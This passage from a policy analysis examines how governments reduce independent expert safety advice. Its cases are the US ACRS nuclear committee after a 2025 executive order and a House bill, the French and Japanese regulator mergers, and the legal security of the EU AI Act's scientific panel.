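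Suppose the members have ten doubts about a reactor. During the meetings, the staff agree to resolve four, and the members drop three because they expect the staff to refuse. The final letter contains the remaining three, which the staff accept. The acceptance rate is 100%, but it leaves out four successes and three failures. The letter the committee withheld in 1966 would not have lowered the rate either, because the AEC could not reject a recommendation it never formally received.

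The number of recommendations is just as hard to interpret. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location for a reactor before the company applies to build one. The committee recommended action on only one. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The staff then asked the applicant for more information and analysis, and included the results in their final report. One recommendation in six reviews could mean the committee was timid, or that the staff had done careful work on fairly simple questions.

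The committee's reviews of combined licences, which allow a company to build and operate a reactor, are a better clue. Its review for Vogtle, the first project to use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, contained many specific recommendations. One, on uncertainty in measuring the reactor's power, led the applicant to revise its application. The committee had no recommendations for William States Lee in South Carolina, the fourth licensed project with that design, or for North Anna in Virginia, the second project with a different design. At South Texas, however, it found a problem with the analysis of fire hazards that existing guidance did not cover, and the staff agreed that the problem needed attention beyond that plant.

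The committee made more recommendations on new designs than on familiar ones. This suggests that its members respond to what they find, because a committee that merely wanted to please the NRC would have little reason to treat them differently. But the evidence comes from only a few reviews and doesn't show whether members had doubts they chose not to raise. Finding out would require comparing the committee's early drafts and discussions with the letters it sent, as Walker did for the 1960s with the help of internal records. The committee now works through most of its draft letters in open session, so outsiders can do at least part of this comparison before the decision is made.

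## What happens when a government wants less outside advice?

A government can reduce outside advice without abolishing its advisers. In the United States, a 2025 executive order directed the NRC to cut the ACRS's work to the legal minimum. France merged IRSN into its nuclear regulator the same year, although ministers said this would strengthen the regulator. Only Congress can end the ACRS's duty to review every new power reactor, and a House committee has approved a bill that would do so.

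### The 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. The order blames the NRC for the shortage of new American reactors. Of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, 133 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks without considering the drawbacks of such caution. It also objects that the agency bills applicants by the hour and so earns more from a slow review. It sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months.

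The executive order requires the NRC to reduce the ACRS's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" for the committee's statutory obligations. It also directs the committee to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the committee must still review each new power reactor and report in public.

The wording has since changed slightly. The NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, which explains how the committee is applying the order, gives the test as "unique, novel and noteworthy". Worsening cracks in an old type of steam generator are noteworthy but hardly novel, so they would pass the White House's test but fail the NRC's. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a committee member who explained the test to the commissioners in June 2026 used "or" instead of "and".

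### What the committee stopped doing

The committee adjusted within weeks. In its notice for a July 2025 meeting, it said it would do other work only when the commissioners directed it to, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews*, an automated summary of the notice.

The ACRS's reviews of licence renewals were among the first to be dropped. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 applications to extend a reactor's original licence, and the ACRS had reviewed every one. After the order, the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from the regulation that requires this review. According to Bowen and colleagues, the agency argued that following the order was in the public interest, and that this counted as the special circumstance an exemption needs. By that reasoning, the NRC could waive any of its own rules that conflicted with an executive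 order, without the public process for changing a rule. Bowen and colleagues call this poor regulatory practice, even though they think most renewals no longer need the committee.

The committee's work on existing plants now depends on requests from the commissioners. They had asked it to look at Seabrook in New Hampshire, where a chemical reaction is damaging the concrete. Members visited the site, held a public meeting and concluded that the owner was managing the problem adequately. This arrangement works for problems the commissioners already know about, but it would have worked badly before Three Mile Island, when a consultant and one committee member understood a danger at operating plants that the NRC's leaders had not noticed.

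The committee's leaders described the other changes in June 2026, at their first briefing to the commissioners since 2024 (transcript in NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). The order and other business had prevented the 2025 briefing. Gregory Halnon, the chairman, said the committee had cut its subcommittees from nine or ten to three. One member now recommends whether a document needs review, whereas previously everyone read it first. This lets the committee dismiss five or six documents at a single meeting.

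A telephone call of an hour or less, which the public cannot listen to, often replaces a subcommittee meeting. This saves travel and is sensible when there is only one question to settle. The ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter on the NRC's overhaul of its licensing rules, acknowledges help from "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements". The committee may have had little choice about closing them, because another executive order, from February 2025, restricts who can see draft rules while the White House reviews them. Bowen and colleagues warn that this restriction may be incompatible with a committee that has to meet in public.

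Halnon also told the commissioners that the committee would follow radioactive material only until it stopped being a hazard, and did not need to examine evacuation plans outside a plant's boundary because other agencies handle them. This division of labour is reasonable today, but if members had kept to it in 1966, they might not have raised the committee's concern about emergency planning.

The committee is also smaller. It had nine members in April 2026 (Bailey, 2026, *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member*), down from 12 in fiscal 2023. Bailey, the committee's executive director, wrote that three members' terms would end in mid-2027. One of them, the only member whose main expertise is in advanced reactor fuels and high-temperature materials, does not want another term. Many of the new designs depend on these fuels and materials. Hiring a member can take a year, so the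 commissioners let the search begin early, and the NRC (2026) invited applications until 30 July.

The order does not explain all of this, because the membership and the support staff had both shrunk before 2025. No comparable staff figure is known from after the order. Halnon said that the committee was holding fewer meetings and writing fewer letters, but he warned the commissioners against reading too much into the trend, because the committee had recently finished several large reviews and rules. The committee had also started to simplify its procedures before 2025, and by Halnon's account the order made the members speed up changes they had already begun.

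### Is the smaller committee still candid?

The June meeting was unusually friendly. Halnon said the committee was independent but also "constrained" by the law, the commissioners' expectations and the executive order. He spoke of being "one team" with the NRC's staff and of helping to meet schedules. The commissioners praised him for it. Commissioner Douglas Weaver recalled that both the staff and the industry used to see an ACRS review as running a gauntlet.

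Advisers who want to be good colleagues may soften what they write, but the members also made unwelcome criticisms. David Petti, the vice-chairman, described a company that wanted to depart from accepted design criteria for a technology it had no experience operating, and that had declared the criteria entirely proprietary. The committee objected in its letter, and the NRC's staff disagreed. Petti thought the company's idea might be fine for a later reactor but not for the first one.

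He also worried that the 18-month deadline, which runs from when the staff accept an application as complete, would put pressure on them to accept weak ones. Many of the new applications contain less analysis than those for the existing plants did, which postpones the hard questions until the operating licence, when the company will already have built the reactor. The "conditional" permit for the Michigan reactor in 1956 had the same problem.

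Petti also criticised staff for applying rules written for water-cooled reactors to designs cooled by liquid sodium. As a result, a company might have to build an expensive test facility to prove that sodium removes heat, which nobody doubts. An experienced adviser can tell a regulator to drop a requirement as well as to add one, so a government in a hurry could miss useful advice by hearing less from the committee.

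### How much time did the reviews take?

Bowen and colleagues tested the complaint that the ACRS delays reactors. For each new reactor application that the NRC had approved since 2000, they measured the time between the staff's advanced draft of the safety evaluation report and the ACRS's report. They then calculated this as a share of the time from the NRC's acceptance of the application to its final approval.

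| Application | Number | Draft to ACRS report | Whole process | ACRS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licence | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 85 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 | 3.1 and 1.4 months | About 24 and 14 months | 11.3% |

The reported range of 3% to 11% therefore consists of three averages, the highest of which is based on two permits for similar reactors by one company.

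The measure leaves out the committee's work before the advanced draft appeared. The South Texas application alone involved 22 subcommittee meetings. If the staff spent weeks preparing for these instead of writing, the committee slowed the process at a stage that Bowen and colleagues don't count. The NRC has not published how many hours the staff spent on this preparation.

It also leaves out most of the work that follows the committee's report. At Grand Gulf, the one early site permit on which the committee recommended action, including the staff's response raises the share to between 16% and 24%. But staff need time to finish their report in any case. For four of the combined licences they took about two months after the committee reported, and for the other four about seven, and the difference had nothing to do with whether the committee had asked for changes. (Bowen and colleagues also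 give an overall average of 10.9 months for this stage, which must be an error, since no application took longer than 7.6.)

The committee's share of licensing time also depends on how long the rest of the process takes. The combined licences took seven years on average, partly because of the applicants. At North Anna, for example, the utility switched reactor designs and then switched back. If the NRC now decides within 18 months, a committee review of two and a half months would take up 14% of the process instead of 3%, even though the review takes the same time. The committee now starts its review as soon as the NRC accepts an application, so most of its work runs alongside the staff's. It needed only one or two meetings for a recent reactor application at Clinch River in Tennessee.

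On this evidence, the committee was a minor cause of delay. It could account for much of the seven-year process only if it had greatly delayed the staff before the advanced draft.

### How much did they cost?

Bowen and colleagues could not find the cost of individual reviews, so they divided the committee's total budget by the number of reports it wrote. Over the four years they examined, the average ranged from $183,000 per report in fiscal 2020 to $245,000 in fiscal 2023.

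The average cost per report is a rough guide at best, because it treats short and long reviews alike and rises when the committee writes less. From 2020 to 2023 it rose by a third while the budget fell slightly. If the executive order reduces the number of letters faster than it reduces the staff, the committee will look even more expensive.

The larger omission is the time that applicants and NRC staff spend on reviews, which may cost more than the committee itself. Bowen and colleagues estimate that skipping a review would save between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars per application in direct costs alone. That saving would matter much more to a start-up with one small reactor than to a utility building a large plant.

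### The case for fewer reviews

Reformers have a stronger case when they object to the committee repeating what are effectively the same reviews than when they object to delay. If a company applies to build the same reactor at ten sites, the law requires the ACRS to review all ten applications. Under NRC rules, the committee already looks only at what differs, such as the site, but it must still write ten reports. Its members, who have perhaps 100 days a year for this work, could spend that time on a design that nobody has built.

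Bowen and colleagues compare changes proposed by several organisations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, recommended in 2023 that Congress end mandatory review and have the committee examine only novel and safety-significant issues, as directed by the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, would also end mandatory review, and its version would delete, perhaps by accident, the clause that makes the committee's reports public. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, would end reviews of applications that use an approved design. It calls the reviews lengthy, often redundant and of low safety value. The ACRS Reform Act, a 2024 bill, would have limited the committee to novel issues or significant safety concerns, with the NRC deciding which applications raised them.

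Bowen and colleagues accept that some reviews are unnecessary, but they disagree with most of the reformers about who should choose. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let its commissioners decide when the committee should review an application, and a year later the new NRC proposed leaving the decision to the committee. Congress passed neither proposal. Bowen and colleagues favour the 1975 proposal. Commissioners have less technical knowledge than the committee, and they would probably rely on advice from staff who may not want their analysis examined.

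Recent politics strengthen their argument. The president dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they worry about being dismissed too. An administration official reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark and said he had pushed back. The Supreme Court has since ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies. The ACRS used to get some indirect protection from the rules that spread commissioners' terms over several administrations, but that protection is now much weaker.

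### The bill before Congress

Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in July 2026. Her office's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026) presents the bill as a way to focus the committee on applications with real safety significance.

The bill goes further. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), the committee could review an application, or advise on a hazard or safety standard, only if the commissioners specifically asked, though it could propose subjects to them. The commissioners would also choose the committee's chair, whom the members now elect. Members could normally serve two terms, instead of the three that the ACRS describes as the usual limit. Reports on applications would remain public, but the commissioners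 could prevent an unwelcome report by not requesting a review.

Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, supported the narrower focus but said she could not vote to "silence" the committee. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports her objection and a similar one from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who cited safety problems that the ACRS had found in NuScale's reactor and in Hermes 2. Both cases show the committee's value, but perhaps the bill would not have prevented those reviews, since both designs were new and conscientious commissioners would have referred them anyway. The greater risk is that commissioners would not refer an application that looks routine, or one that the White House badly wants approved.

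The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 14 July, after Harshbarger promised to work on the Democrats' concerns. In early September the full Energy and Commerce Committee sent it to the House floor unanimously, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. House discusses new nuclear reactors, permitting reform bills* (2026). The unanimous vote may mean the sponsors softened the provision Castor opposed.

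The order reduces the ACRS to its statutory minimum. If the bill passed as introduced, it would reduce that minimum to whatever the commissioners requested.

### France merges its experts into the regulator

The French government announced in February 2023 that it would merge most of IRSN into the nuclear regulator, ASN. France was planning new reactors and wanted to run its old ones longer, so the regulator faced much more work. Ministers argued that the merger would make technical reviews smoother, strengthen the regulator's own expertise and make better use of scarce specialists.

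IRSN's staff went on strike that month. They and other critics feared that experts would become less frank once they worked for the decision-makers, and that the public might lose a separate opinion to compare with the regulator's. Critics also objected that reorganising both bodies would distract them just as the new reactor files arrived, and might drive specialists away. IRSN's recruitment difficulties in 2023 gave this objection some support.

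The government had attached the merger to a bill to speed up reactor construction, which left little time for debate. In March 2023 the Assemblée nationale voted to keep the two bodies separate. That December, after a parliamentary science office had endorsed the merger, the government introduced a bill devoted to it, and both houses approved it. The law of 21 May 2024 created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which began work on 1 January 2025.

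To preserve some of the old separation, the law requires ASNR to distinguish the people responsible for an expert assessment from those who prepare the decision based on it. ASNR's internal rules set much of the detail. In a case like the Flamanville welds, one group of engineers would judge whether the welds were safe and another would draft the order to the operator.

Such a rule can stop an official from changing an analysis because it is inconvenient, but it does less about pressures that affect both groups. They share a leadership that sets priorities, divides the budget and decides promotions, and an engineer who wants to become a manager may end up working for colleagues she has contradicted. In 2019 anyone could see that IRSN and ASN had reached their views on the welds separately. At ASNR, readers have to trust that a published expert opinion was final before anyone began drafting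 the decision.

The merger may, however, have made the experts more independent of the government, even though it brought them closer to the regulator. IRSN depended on ministries for supervision and money, whereas ASNR is an independent authority that ministers cannot instruct. Which change matters more will depend on whether pressure comes from the regulator or the ministries. ASNR is too new for anyone to know how its experts behave when a major decision on a new reactor goes against them.

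### Japan's merger had a different purpose

In March 2014, Japan merged its technical support organisation, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), into its nuclear regulator. JNES had supported an earlier regulator that belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced that regulator with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority needed people who could challenge the utilities' engineers, and absorbing JNES gave it several hundred technical staff at once.

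The merger was not an attempt to hear less from experts. Under the old arrangement there was a separate support organisation and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission, but neither had made the regulator take the risk of a long power failure seriously. The merger did not solve every problem, since an IAEA review team that visited in 2016 still advised the new authority to attract more competent and experienced staff.

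Japan and France chose similar structures for different reasons, so a merger is weak evidence of what a government wants. Better evidence is whether the research budget survives and whether the experts' opinions are still published when they disagree with the decision.

### How secure is the EU panel?

The EU's scientific panel is new but has a firm legal basis. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel, and Article 90 lets the panel send qualified alerts. Changing either article would take a new law, agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, appears to have left both articles unchanged, since the Commission's original proposal did not amend them and the panel has continued to meet under the same rules.

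Many of the rules that make the panel useful are in the implementing regulation, which is easier to change than the Act. The regulation caps the panel at 60 members and sets their two-year terms, the majority needed for an alert and the AI Office's two-week deadlines. The Commission can amend it if a committee of member-state representatives approves, and the Parliament has no vote. For example, an amendment that required two-thirds of the members to support an alert would raise the threshold from 31 votes to 40. The Act would still guarantee the panel's right to warn the AI Office, but the panel would use that right less often.

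The member states are a check on the Commission, since they bargained hard over the regulation, but they may not object to a weaker panel. A government with a promising AI company at home could have the same reasons as the Commission to want fewer alerts.

The American experience suggests that a regulator wanting less advice would first cut work that the statute does not explicitly require. The ACRS lost its reviews of licence renewals, which were based on a regulation, and most of its work on existing plants, which was based on a broad reading of the law. It kept its reviews of new reactors because Congress had made them compulsory. The AI Act does not require the panel to review any model before release, so the Commission could reduce the panel's ordinary work by asking it for less.

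If the House bill became law, the panel would have one advantage over the ACRS, because it can begin work on an alert without anyone's permission. That right matters little unless members are willing to use it. The Commission could also shrink the panel without amending the rules, which set 60 members only as a maximum. The current members' terms end in mid-2028.
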